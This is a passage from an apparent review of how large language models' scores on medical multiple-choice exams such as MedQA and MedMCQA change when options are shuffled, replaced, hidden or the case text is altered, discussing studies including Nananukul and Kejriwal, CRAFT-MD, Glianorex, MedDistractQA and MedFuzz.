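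*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) used a larger sample, 1,037 questions from the US law-school admission test, which allowed it to establish equivalence within a narrower margin of two points for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Leading models' results changed on 0.5% to 6.2% of the questions and small models' on 25% to 30%, with gains and losses roughly balanced.

The MedQA result is also limited as a test of memory because MedQA's published order is already shuffled, so a model could remember it only from the dataset, not from the original exam. On 200 MedMCQA questions, all four of Afrasyab's models scored between 1.5 and 2.5 points lower when the options were shuffled. Some memory of the published order could explain the drop, but so could chance, or a few options such as "both A and B" that stop making sense when the others move. The four models' agreement is weaker evidence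 than four separate experiments would be, because they all answered the same questions.

The order of the answer options has a clearer effect where models are less sure of the answer. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on medical question sets with the options in their original order and in two shuffled orders, and found that smaller models' scores tended to vary more. Among the leading models, Grok 4 stood out on M-ARC, a small and difficult set, where its scores differed by 11 points across the orders but by only two points across repeated runs in one fixed order. GPT-5.1's scores differed by five points across the orders and three points across the repeated runs, so much of its variation was random.

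Two papers report far larger effects, but their numbers are hard to accept as reported. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) found that Google's MedGemma changed 59.1% of its MedMCQA answers when the options were reordered. In one example, it correctly chose the artery listed as B, then chose B again after reordering put a different artery there. Its accuracy fell by up to 27.4 points from a baseline of 47.6%, which would put it below the 25% expected from guessing. But in a different experiment in the same paper, its accuracy averaged 45.1% over four orders, with 70% agreement between them.

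In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on MedQA fell from 76.5% to 32.0% after the answer options were shuffled once. The model could have memorised the letters of the correct answers, but a scoring program that failed to update those letters after the shuffle could also cause such a drop. The result also conflicts with most of the other evidence, including the larger GPT-4o's high scores on the shuffled physics exams.

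### When the answer or the case is missing

The last two columns of the table come from tests in which the models were not supposed to choose any of the listed medical answers. One was NOTA replacement. In the other, Afrasyab removed the description of the patient, kept the final question and the options, and added the option "There is not enough information to answer this question". In both tests, the prompt told the models that one option was meant for a missing answer or missing information, and to choose it if it was the most appropriate.

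After the correct option was removed, the newer models' accuracy was two to ten points lower than on the original questions. Four of the six older models in Bedi and colleagues' experiment lost more than 25 points. The newer models may be better at rejecting every option, but the explicit invitation to do so probably helped. Some of the remaining errors may be defensible. Bedi and colleagues' clinician accepted only 68 of 100 altered MedQA questions, so even Opus's 18 "wrong" choices could, in principle, all be on questions with a reasonable alternative.

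On MedMCQA, the models chose a wrong option 25% to 41% of the time after the correct one was deleted. With the case removed, they chose a listed option 86% to 92% of the time, but this is little evidence of how cautious they are, because many of these short questions describe no patient. Those questions had no case to remove, so the models could still answer them. Afrasyab therefore treats the result as a fault in the test.

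### Writing harder distractors with a knowledge graph

Shuffling keeps weak distractors weak. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation*, replaced them with options designed to mislead. A knowledge graph is a network in which each node is a concept, such as a disease or a drug, and each link is a known relationship between two concepts. Theirs, called PrimeKG, covers 17,080 diseases and about four million relationships. The method works as follows:

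1. The language model DeepSeek-V3 picks out the medical terms in the question and in the key. In the invented chest X-ray question, these would include "chest pain" and "pneumothorax".
2. A program matches each term to a node in the graph. If no name matches exactly, it takes the node closest in meaning, provided the similarity score exceeds 0.85. Otherwise, DeepSeek-V3 chooses from the ten closest nodes.
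3. Starting from each term in the question, the program follows links through the graph. At every step it discards nodes that belong to the key and keeps the neighbours closest in meaning to the question and key combined. A path from "chest pain" might lead to pleurisy, an inflammation of the lining around the lungs.
4. DeepSeek-V3 receives the question, the key and these paths, and writes three options that should be wrong but plausible enough to confuse an experienced clinician. It may ignore the paths if they don't help.
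5. The new distractors replace the old ones, and the options are shuffled.

For step 3, a separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents its meaning. If v is the vector for a neighbouring node and z the vector for the question and key together, their closeness is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (v · z) / (|v| |z|)

Yang and colleagues tested six models on six question sets. Average accuracy fell by 10.1 to 11.6 points, depending on the model. The table gives the results for two of them.

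| Question set | DeepSeek V3, original | DeepSeek V3, new distractors | Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | Gemini 2.5 Flash, new distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedBullets | 70.2% | 59.6% | 76.6% | 65.0% |
| MedQA | 85.0% | 70.0% | 88.6% | 74.4% |
| *Lancet* questions | 72.7% | 56.3% | 74.2% | 57.9% |
| MedMCQA | 76.9% | 66.2% | 78.7% | 67.4% |
| *NEJM* questions | 75.6% | 59.3% | 81.2% | 65.6% |
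| MedXpertQA | 21.7% | 30.1% | 30.0% | 36.8% |
| Average | 67.0% | 56.9% | 71.5% | 61.2% |

They also measured the effect of order alone for DeepSeek V3 and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Shuffling the options changed the average score across the six sets by at most 0.82 points, with either the old or the new distractors. Scores on some individual sets moved by two or three points in opposite directions, and the paper does not report how many answers changed. Still, the content of the distractors affected the scores far more than their order did.

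The graph made the distractors only slightly harder overall. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote them without it, average accuracy was two to five points higher. On MedQA, however, the distractors written without the graph were harder for five of the six models.

### Weak options or harder questions?

A model that can name the diagnosis from the question text alone should give the same answer whichever wrong options accompany it. The drop therefore suggests that models sometimes reach the correct answer by eliminating weak alternatives. Assuming four options in both versions, correcting DeepSeek V3's MedQA scores for chance implies that it knew 80% of the answers with the old wrong options and 60% with the new ones. The model's knowledge did not change between the tests, so either the old options helped it do better than guessing, or the new ones drew it away from the correct answer.

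Eliminating wrong options is not always a shortcut. Ruling out gout in a breathless patient takes some medical knowledge, though not much, and physicians also reach diagnoses by exclusion. But in practice, physicians aren't given the correct diagnosis alongside three weak alternatives. If a model needs those alternatives to find the answer, its exam score overstates how often it could make the diagnosis unaided.

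The new distractors may also be too close to the correct answer. The program searches for concepts similar to the key and excludes only the nodes it has matched to the key, so a subtype or near-synonym could become a distractor. The prompt forbids options that are even partly correct, but Yang and colleagues report no check by a clinician. DeepSeek V3's score on MedQA fell 15 points with distractors it had written itself. It had the key only while writing them, so lack of knowledge could explain its errors on the test, but some of its choices might have been defensible.

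The MedXpertQA results are another reason not to assume that a lower score exposes a shortcut. All six models scored three to nine points higher on this benchmark with the new distractors. The original distractors were probably harder than DeepSeek-V3's replacements, which is a more plausible explanation than the same procedure revealing shortcuts on MedQA and hidden knowledge on MedXpertQA. The original questions may also have had more than the three distractors that the printed prompt asks for, since some models scored far below 25% on them.

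Warner and colleagues made a smaller change, using a version of MedBullets with one extra wrong option. Larger models generally lost less accuracy than smaller ones, which would be expected if they more often settled on an answer before comparing the options. Guessing alone should cause some loss, as with GPT-4 on the five-option MedQA.

The drop in MedQA scores after distractor replacement is thus good evidence that the scores depend on how tempting the wrong answers are, but weak evidence of a shortcut. Clinicians could narrow the explanations by removing every new distractor they consider a defensible answer. Errors on the remaining questions would show that the model cannot tell the right diagnosis from a close alternative, a gap in medical knowledge that the easier options had hidden.

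## How much of the score depends on seeing the options?

More tempting distractors lower models' scores by about ten percentage points, and removing the options lowers them far more. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave twelve models 2,576 exam questions with and without the options, and average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% without them. They conclude that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score measures the ability to use the options rather than medical knowledge. The drop probably overstates how much the score depends on that ability, because some questions have no single right answer without the options. In a smaller experiment in which clinicians marked the answers, one model's score fell by about six points and another's by about two.

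### The drop by model and question set

The questions came from MedQA (1,273), MedMCQA (1,000) and MedBullets (303), a set of practice cases for the later stages of the US licensing exam. Without the options, each model had to write out its answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 then accepted or rejected each answer after seeing the text of the correct option, but not its letter. Nananukul and Kejriwal left a fourth set, PubMedQA, out of this test because its answers are always "yes", "no" or "maybe", so hiding the options changes little.

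| Model | With options | Without options | Drop in points | Drop on MedQA | Drop on MedMCQA | Drop on MedBullets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% | 23.9 | 18.2 | 31.7 | 21.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77.4% | 49.9% | 27.4 | 23.3 | 34.3 | 22.1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.9% | 57.1% | 27.8 | 23.2 | 33.2 | 29.7 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | 60.7% | 28.9 | 24.5 | 35.3 | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.9% | 60.0% | 28.9 | 25.3 | 34.3 | 26.4 |
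| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.6% | 58.9% | 29.7 | 25.1 | 35.5 | 29.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.5% | 53.4% | 31.2 | 29.1 | 34.7 | 28.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 72.6% | 41.2% | 31.3 | 28.3 | 36.8 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 30.1% | 32.6 | 32.4 | 32.4 | 34.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3% | 46.5% | 36.8 | 36.7 | 37.3 | 35.3 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 48.5% | 37.6 | 35.9 | 41.4 | 32.3 |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8% | 38.8% | 40.0 | 42.4 | 40.4 | 28.4 |
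| Average | 82.3% | 50.9% | 31.3 | 28.7 | 35.6 | 28.4 |

All twelve drops were statistically significant by McNemar's test. Two further models, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen 3.5 35B, lost 27.1 and 30.1 points but are not included in the averages. Ten of the twelve models had their largest drop on MedMCQA, whose short questions often make little sense without the options.

MedGemma, Google's medical model, had the two largest drops. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that models trained on medical data rely more on the options than general models do. Two models from one family are weak evidence for that, and on MedBullets the smaller MedGemma's score fell no more than the average model's.

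Some models may also have scored lower without the options because they wrote much less. According to the paper's cost records, MedGemma 27B used about 1,620 tokens per question with the options and about 180 without them, counting both the prompt and the answer (a token is a word or a piece of one). The questions alone average 82 words, so without the options the model can have written little besides its final answer. MedGemma 4B and Qwen 3.5 9B also used about 90% fewer tokens, and these three models had the three largest drops in score. The figures with options include PubMedQA, whose prompts are longer, but that cannot explain a ninefold difference. Nananukul and Kejriwal describe the questions, models and decoding as identical in the two conditions and do not discuss how much less some models wrote.

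Shorter reasoning is unlikely to be the main cause of the average drop. Qwen 3.7 Plus used only a quarter fewer tokens but still lost 28.9 points. Qwen 3.5 9B scored only about three points lower on the multiple-choice questions with its reasoning mode switched off, though reasoning may matter more when a model has to come up with the answer itself.

Nananukul and Kejriwal also argue that the options make small models look closer to large ones than they are, since the larger model in each pair led by 10.1 points with the options and 13.4 without. Their supplement notes that this depends on the scale. A ten-point lead means more near the top of the range, because going from 80% to 90% halves the errors, while going from 45% to 55% removes less than a fifth of them. When they compared odds instead of percentages, the gap no longer widened when the options were removed.

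### What else changes when the options go

Some of the lost marks were lucky guesses. The chance correction gives

(0.823 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 76.4%

so blind guessing accounts for about six of the 31 points, and educated guessing may account for more.

Models lose other marks because some questions don't make sense without their options. Nananukul and Kejriwal used every question in their sample and kept the original wording, including "which of the following". One MedMCQA question is "Which of the following is a tool used in gene editing?", and the keyed answer is CRISPR. GPT-OSS 20B wrote "CRISPR-Cas9" and got the mark. A model that named zinc-finger nucleases, which are also gene-editing tools, would presumably have lost it. Another question, which reads in full "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is", can't be answered without the options. The paper does not count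 the questions that fail NBME's cover-the-options rule, so the size of this part of the drop is unknown.

The judge could also have been too strict. To check, Nananukul and Kejriwal hired a licensed veterinarian with training in pathology and pharmacology to review 25 accepted and 25 rejected answers. The veterinarian agreed with all 25 rejections and 24 of the acceptances, and called the remaining one borderline. If more than about 11% of the judge's rejections were wrong, there would be less than a one-in-twenty chance of finding no mistakes in 25 of them. Since the judge rejected about half of all answers, such mistakes probably explain no more than five or six points of the drop. The veterinarian saw the judge's verdict and reason before rating them, which may have encouraged agreement. Nananukul and Kejriwal also wrote more lenient marking rules, but they report no scores under them.

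A correct rejection can still be unfair to the model. An answer may differ from the key and yet be good medicine, and a review of whether the judge applied the key properly will not find such cases unless the reviewer questions the key itself. (The veterinarian did question two of the 50 keys.)

In the paper, the judge rejected roughly 15,000 answers, and only 482 of them repeated a distractor word for word. Of the answers it accepted, about a quarter repeated the key word for word. If models that mean a distractor also use its exact wording about a quarter of the time, then about 1,900 of the rejected answers, or one in eight, named a distractor, and the rest named something that wasn't among the options.

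This estimate is rough, but it suggests that the models gave a distractor less often without the options, on perhaps 6% of the questions instead of about 18%. Unlisted answers would therefore account for the entire drop in score. Some of them must be mistakes that the list would have prevented. Others could be correct answers to a question that allows several, or answers less specific than the key. Clinicians could sort them by reading each question and answer without knowing the key.

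Subtracting six points for guessing and up to six for the judge leaves 19 to 25 points. The published data are not enough to determine how much of this comes from questions unsuited to the format and how much from knowledge that a model can recognize but not produce. The FreeMedQA experiment found that people also lose marks without the options, so even the gap between recognizing and producing an answer is not unique to AI.

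### When clinicians mark the answers

*The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* (Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues, 2026) compared two reasoning models and found much smaller losses. It used 162 questions from the medical part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. For the open-ended format, the researchers removed the options and the final "Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?" and asked for a diagnosis and a list of alternatives. This request did not suit the nine questions on statistics. Two physicians each marked half of the free answers, and a third resolved the doubtful ones.

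DeepSeek R1 fell from 86.4% to 80.9%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 90.7% to 88.9%. According to the paper's error counts, DeepSeek went from right to wrong on 14 questions and from wrong to right on five, while Gemini did so on 11 and eight. Neither drop is statistically significant by the test Bajwa and colleagues used (p = 0.07 for DeepSeek and p = 0.65 for Gemini). With only 162 questions, the true drop could still be as large as about 11 points for DeepSeek or 7 for Gemini, but the results rule out a 30-point drop for either model.

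Removing the options lowered the scores so little partly because a blind guess among ten options succeeds only one time in ten, so few marks came from luck to begin with. The new prompt also asked a question that could be answered without options, and people marked the answers. Bajwa and colleagues ran both models through Perplexity, an AI search engine, and Gemini's open-ended answers cited an average of 22.5 references. A model that can look up a disease does not have to recall it, and it might even find the exam question online. The experiment is therefore closer to a doctor working with a search engine than to a closed-book exam.

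Bajwa and colleagues judged 17 of Gemini's 18 wrong answers in the open-ended format to be clinically reasonable but absent from the original list of options. Counting those 17 as correct would raise Gemini's score without the options to 99%, above its multiple-choice score. That would be too generous, because nobody checked its multiple-choice errors for reasonable answers in the same way, and the physicians who judged the open-ended answers knew the key. Still, the finding is direct evidence that unlisted answers can be clinically reasonable. Such answers probably make up most of the rejected ones in Nananukul and Kejriwal's data.

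### From a written case to a conversation

Even without options, an exam question hands over the patient's history in tidy form. Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, removed that help as well. Their method, CRAFT-MD, replaces the written case with a simulated consultation:

1. One language model plays the patient. It has the case description and answers questions in everyday language.
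2. The model under test asks about symptoms, medical history, medications and family history until it is confident of a diagnosis.
3. It then picks from four options or, in the open-ended format, names the disease.
4. Another language model decides whether a free answer matches the key, allowing for synonyms.

Medical experts read a sample of the conversations to check the models that played the patient and the marker. Of the 2,000 cases, 1,800 came from MedQA and 100 came from an online bank of skin cases. The other 100 were new skin cases that had never been public.

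| Model | Written case, options | Written case, no options | Conversation, options | Conversation, no options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.7% | 37.5% | 46.7% | 16.9% |
| Mistral-v2-7b | 63.7% | 22.2% | 42.6% | 6.6% |
| LLaMA-2-7b | 39.5% | 16.9% | 31.9% | 6.6% |

These models are now several generations old, so the differences between columns are more interesting than the scores themselves, which are weak evidence about current systems. GPT-4's score fell 33 points when the answer options were removed and 19 points when a conversation replaced the written case. Together, the two changes lowered it by 56 points. Every question asked for a diagnosis, so vague questions such as "which of the following is true" cannot explain the drop, although more than one diagnosis may have been reasonable for some patients.

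Johri and colleagues also tested GPT-4 when it was given only the patient's opening description and asked no questions. It named the right disease in 13.3% of cases without options and chose the right one from four options in 52.0%. Guessing alone cannot explain the difference, because a model that knew 13.3% of the answers and guessed evenly on the rest would score about 35%. The other 17 points must have come from the options themselves, presumably because even a short complaint is enough to rule out some of the diseases listed. For example, if a patient reports blisters and only one of the four diseases causes them, the answer is clear without further questions.

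The conversation could lower accuracy because the model fails to combine details scattered over many replies, or because some details never come up. To separate these causes, Johri and colleagues rewrote each finished conversation as a single paragraph. With the options, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 62.7% to 66.9%, still far below the 82.0% it reached with the original case. Without the options, accuracy barely changed (26.4% to 27.2%). Scattered details therefore caused only a small part of the loss, and most of it probably came from facts in the written case that the model did not ask about or the simulated patient did not mention.

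*A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* reports an independent test of the method on neurosurgery board exam questions. Accuracy again fell when a conversation replaced the written case. Poor history-taking would matter in a clinic, but it is a different weakness from relying on the answer options, and a multiple-choice exam is not designed to detect it.

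### Options without the question

The reverse test shows the options and hides the question. A model should then do no better than chance, unless the options contain clues to the answer. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, ran this test with four open models on MMLU, a school science exam called ARC, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model beat a baseline that always picks the most common correct letter, by as much as 33 points.

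LLaMA-2 70B achieved that margin on HellaSwag, where it chose the right continuation 58.5% of the time without seeing the scene. People had written the correct continuations and a language model had written the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed the answer. The same could happen in Yang and colleagues' experiment, where DeepSeek-V3 wrote the knowledge-graph distractors and human exam writers wrote the correct answers. If models can detect the difference in style, it made the new questions easier, and the distractors were more tempting than the ten-point drop suggests.

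Balepur and colleagues tested three explanations for the high scores, one of which was that the models had memorized the answers. They restored the question but either replaced all four options with the correct answer, left the options blank, or omitted them, and then asked for the letter of the answer. Only a model that remembered the letter could do well, and at best the models barely beat the baseline. This rules out memorized letters, but the models could still have memorized the wording of the correct answers.

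Another explanation was that some options look right by themselves. To test this, the models were asked to judge each option alone as true or false. If a model marked n options as true and the correct option was among them, it scored 1/n, as if it had guessed among those n. If it marked none as true, it scored 0.25. On ARC and MMLU, these scores were lower than those with all four options in view, so the models must have benefited from comparing the options. For instance, a list with three odd numbers and one even number may suggest that the even number is special.

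The third explanation was that models work out the hidden question from the options. Balepur and colleagues told each model to write a question that would fit the options and then answer it. Accuracy was similar to that in the plain test. On ARC, they looked at 43 cases in which LLaMA-2 had picked the right answer and written a question that one of the options could answer. In 42% of them, its question had the same meaning as the hidden one. A model that does this is using knowledge, though not in the way the exam was meant to test it.

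The models Balepur and colleagues tested date from 2023, and none of the three benchmarks is a medical exam, though MMLU includes some medical subjects. The newer models in Afrasyab's experiment usually declined to answer MedQA questions without the case, but he had given them the option to decline, so we can't tell from this result how often they would have chosen the correct answer if forced to pick one.

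### Do the models remember the questions?

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for contamination with the same task, in which a model has to write the hidden question from its options. They also gave the models a hint about the type of exam, and the LLM judge decided whether each model's question asked for the same thing as the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8% of the questions and GPT-5.6 Luna on 25.9%. The two MedGemma models succeeded on 17.9% and 15.5%, and the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 9.3%.

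The rates were higher for models with higher multiple-choice accuracy (a correlation of 0.87), which could reflect either memory or skill at inference. Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore compared each model's accuracy on the questions it could rebuild with its accuracy on those it could not.

| Average accuracy over twelve models | Questions the model rebuilt | Questions it could not rebuild |
|---|---|---|
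| With options | 88.4% | 81.0% |
| Without options | 62.9% | 48.4% |

The models did better on the questions they had rebuilt, but there were too few of those to raise the score much. Dropping every rebuilt question would lower average multiple-choice accuracy from 82.3% to 81.0%. Accuracy for Qwen 3.7 Plus, which rebuilt the most, would fall from 89.6% to 88.0%.

Even the gap between the two columns may have nothing to do with memory, because a question about a famous disease is easier to answer and also easier to guess from its options. In the paper's supplement, Nananukul and Kejriwal checked this by comparing different models on the same question. Models that had rebuilt the question were not significantly more likely to answer it correctly (odds ratio 1.07, p = 0.43). The advantage therefore seems to come from the questions themselves rather than from any one model's familiarity with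 them.

They also looked for traces of the original text. Two separate runs of Claude Opus 5.5 examined 120 of the successful reconstructions. Both runs judged that a model could infer 107 of them from the options and textbook knowledge, and neither found a distinctive detail from the original. But the reconstruction prompt had asked for a minimal question without invented patient details, so a remembered detail had little chance of appearing.

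In a stronger check, the models saw the first half of 180 longer questions and had to complete each one, once with the dataset's name and once without. If they had memorized the text, the name should have helped. The name made no difference on average, and nearly word-for-word completions were rare either way (10 of 2,160 attempts with the name and 4 without).

The reconstruction test has a weakness that the paper's caveats only partly cover. It requires the model to produce a question from its answer options, which is the reverse of what an exam requires. A student who has memorized an answer sheet might recognize each question and still be unable to write it from the four options. Similarly, a model might remember the answers to some of the questions it failed to rebuild, so steady accuracy on those questions does not prove that it reasoned its way to the answers. The completion test does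 not rule this out either, because a model can remember an answer without remembering the exact words of the case.

The drop in accuracy without options is better evidence against memorization. A model that has memorized a question and the text of its answer should be able to write that answer without seeing the options. If most correct multiple-choice answers came from this kind of memorization, accuracy would not have fallen by 31 points. A model that had memorized only the answer letters would also do worse without the options, but the shuffling experiments found little sign of that in strong models.

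Liu and colleagues also found that models did as well on a Japanese exam released after their training cut-offs as on an older one. Johri and colleagues found no overlap between their 2,000 cases and GPT-4's training data, though their detection method can miss some overlap. Contamination may add a point or two to current scores on text questions, but it is a poor explanation for most of each score.

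### An exam on an organ that does not exist

The surest way to rule out memory is to ask about something that no existing textbook covers. *Multiple Choice Questions and Large Languages Models* (June 2024) introduced the Glianorex, an invented organ. The researchers had GPT-4 write a textbook about it in English and French, then produced multiple-choice questions on the contents. The tested models never saw the textbook but still averaged around 67%, and large models did only slightly better than small ones.

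The later version of the work, *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025), added a comparison with physicians. The models averaged 64% and the physicians 27%. The physicians did about as well as someone guessing among four options, as expected when the questions are about a fictional organ. After the chance correction, the models performed as if they knew 52% of the answers. Griot and colleagues traced the models' performance to superficial cues, test-taking strategies and made-up reasoning.

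The Glianorex result is the clearest evidence in this section that a model can score well on a medical-looking exam without the knowledge the exam is meant to test. It is less clear how far this applies to real exams. If an invented question asked which Glianorex hormone speeds up the heart, and one option was "cardiorexin", the name would give the answer away to physicians as well as models. The physicians scored close to chance, so such obvious hints must have been uncommon. The models more likely picked up on consistent differences in how GPT-4 phrases true and false statements, which could be familiar to a language model trained on similar text. Human exam writers also leave cues, but not necessarily the same ones or as many.

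On the English questions, but not the French ones, models with additional training on medical text did better than the general models they were built from. That training cannot have taught them anything about the Glianorex. It may have made them more familiar with the style of English-language medical exams, and if so, some of their advantage on real exams could also come from that familiarity.

Repeating the study with 2026 models would require a new fictional organ, because the Glianorex has been public for more than two years and may be in their training data. It would also help if people wrote half of the questions. If the models still scored far above chance on that half while physicians did not, GPT-4's writing style could not explain their scores.

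## Do answers change when irrelevant details of the case change?

Researchers can also edit the patient's story and leave the answer options alone. This does change models' answers, but how often depends on the type of edit and how hard the researchers search for one that changes the answer. In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) added one misleading sentence to each question, and commercial models' scores fell by about four percentage points on average. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, published in *Nature Health*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) report that 94% of initially correct answers flipped. But their program had up to five attempts at each question, and half of its methods deliberately changed the correct answer.

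The right response depends on the kind of edit. Suppose the stem of the invented chest X-ray question describes the X-ray in words.

| Edit to the stem | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| New wording, same meaning | "Short of breath" becomes "breathless" | Keep the answer |
| Added detail with no bearing on the case | "Her neighbour keeps bees" | Keep the answer |
| Small change to a fact that matters | The X-ray shows fluid, instead of air, around the right lung | Change the answer to pleural effusion |

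A model that ignored every small edit would look perfectly robust to new wording and added details, but it would also ignore edits that matter, such as the one involving the fluid. Tests of robustness therefore need some edits that should change the answer.

### New words for the same facts

Patients often say "Advil" or "Tylenol" where an exam uses the drug's generic name. *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (Gallifant et al., 2024) introduces RABBITS, a dataset that swaps brand and generic names in MedQA and MedMCQA questions, using pairs of names matched by physicians. Accuracy fell consistently, by 1% to 10%. Gallifant and colleagues suspect contamination, since they found test questions in widely used training datasets, and a model that has memorised a question may answer it less accurately when a familiar word is replaced.

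A model might also not know the brand name well, which would matter for a chatbot that talks to patients. Asking each model separately which generic drug a brand name refers to would help to distinguish this gap in knowledge from reliance on memorised wording. If accuracy still fell on questions where the model knew both names, memorised wording would be a better explanation. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the drop is now mostly of historical interest.

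In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) used a language model to swap or remove markers of the patient's gender, or to change the patient's tone by adding hedges such as "maybe" and "kind of" or exclamations and words like "really". They also turned some written descriptions into a conversation or a summary of one. Four models and 36 medical students then judged 800 versions of the cases, deciding whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a test or referral. These decisions have no answer key, so the experiment measures how stable they are, not how accurate.

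Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that gender and tone affect models more than people, while conversations and summaries affect people more than models. The contrast is shakier than it looks because they measured the two halves differently. For gender and tone they used mutual information, which shows how well the decision on the original case predicts the decision on the edited one:

MI = Σ P(a, b) × ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

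Here a is the original decision, b is the new one, and the sum covers the four combinations of yes and no. This measure is a problem for the models in this study because they almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended a test or referral. A model that orders a test for all 100 patients both before and after the edit has a mutual information of zero, even though none of its decisions changed. Students who order tests for 60 of the 100 patients in each version, but change ten decisions, score 0.35.

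For conversations and summaries, Gourabathina and colleagues instead counted how many decisions changed. A model that always orders a test looks perfectly stable by this measure, so the models' one-sided answers could have produced much of both findings. The students' changes also include ordinary disagreement between people, because no student saw two versions of the same patient.

Even a real change of decision after a gender swap can be reasonable. Gourabathina and colleagues removed conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer, but many other diseases are more common in one sex. Lupus, for example, mostly affects women, so a doctor may reasonably look for it sooner in a woman than in a man with the same symptoms.

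### Sentences that point to a wrong answer

Vishwanath and colleagues call their set of altered MedQA questions MedDistractQA. For each question, GPT-4o took a medical term from a randomly chosen wrong option and used it in a sentence that had no bearing on the patient. Some sentences use the term in a non-medical sense, and others attribute the condition to a bystander, such as a relative or a pet.

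One question describes a six-year-old boy with painful urination and red urine, and asks about the virus responsible. The usual cause is adenovirus, whose DNA is double-stranded. In the altered version, the patient also jokes that a mystery novel's plot is "as twisted as a single-stranded DNA". GPT-4o's explanation cited this phrase as a crucial hint. The model chose the single-stranded DNA virus, which it identified as parvovirus, even though its explanation included the fact that parvovirus does not typically cause urinary infections.

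| Models | Average drop, non-medical use of the term | Average drop, condition of a bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 3.8 points | 3.7 points |
| General open models | 10.9 points | 10.6 points |
| Medical open models | 10.0 points | 9.0 points |

Individual drops ranged from 1.3 to 17.9 points. Models with higher scores on the original questions tended to lose less, and commercial reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were the most robust. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference.

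Vishwanath and colleagues conclude that language models cannot separate relevant from irrelevant clinical information. But every added sentence names something from a wrong option, so a model could fail because of the extra text itself or because it treats the sentence as a clue. The word "hint" in GPT-4o's response supports the second explanation, at least for that question. Exam writers seldom include a sentence for no reason, and a model that has learned this will treat the novel as relevant. This shortcut works on ordinary exams but can cause errors with real medical notes, which contain many irrelevant details.

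Extra text may lower scores even when it doesn't point to a wrong option. When Vishwanath and colleagues added relevant passages from *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook, most models' scores also fell, though slightly less than with the misleading sentences. The changes ranged from a loss of 10.3 points to a gain of 1.9. A cleaner control would add sentences unrelated to any option, like the one about the neighbour's bees. Comparing the drop from those sentences with the drop from the misleading ones would show how much of the damage comes from the false clue.

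o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in early 2025, and their small losses are the best guide here to what a single misleading sentence does to a strong model. *EXCISE* (2026), which introduces a method for finding and removing distracting sentences, uses MedDistractQA again, but on three open models with about eight billion parameters each. Such small models are a poor stand-in for the 2026 flagships.

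### Small changes that should change the answer

A model can also fail by giving the usual answer to an unusual case. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution blocks a better one. *MedEinst* (2026) tests for it with counterfactual cases, in which the familiar pattern leads to the wrong diagnosis. It reports that frontier models had high baseline accuracy but remained "severely susceptible to statistical shortcuts". It leaves open how the effect influences diagnosis when the disease is rare or the patient has several complex conditions.

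mARC-QA, which Warner and colleagues call M-ARC in their shuffling experiment, also consists of cases where the familiar pattern misleads. A low score on such cases fits the Einstellung effect, but it could also mean that the questions are hard. Pairing each misleading case with an ordinary version helps to separate these explanations. If a model diagnoses the ordinary patient correctly and gives the same diagnosis after a decisive fact has changed, it has either missed the fact or failed to see what it implies.

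Pan and colleagues made a simpler change, replacing one number in the case with an impossible one. In one question, a two-year-old with anaemia and kidney trouble has 4,500,000 platelets per cubic millimetre of blood instead of 45,000. The altered question adds the option "There is false/impossible information in the text" and tells the model to choose it if it is true. DeepSeek-V3 failed this question.

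Failing to flag an impossible value could be dangerous, especially if it is a dose. But a doctor who noticed the extra zeros would probably assume a typing error, and the child's other results would still support the original diagnosis. A model that made the same correction without flagging it in its answer would fail the test even though its medical reasoning was sound. Its written reasoning could show whether it had detected the impossible value.

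### Searching for an edit that works

The sentences in MedDistractQA stayed the same whatever the models answered. *MedFuzz* (Ness, Matton and colleagues, 2024) instead used one model to look for details that would mislead another. GPT-4, the attacker, had access to the correct answer and added patient characteristics meant to exploit medical stereotypes without changing that answer. If the target still answered correctly, GPT-4 used the target's reasoning and confidence in each option to analyze why the edit had failed, then tried again, up to five times.

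Ness and colleagues ran this search on 1,181 MedQA questions with seven target models. Accuracy fell with each further attempt, though by less each time. After five attempts, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored about as well as the average human examinee, who scores 76.6% according to the paper. All seven models are now old, but two problems with the method also affect newer work.

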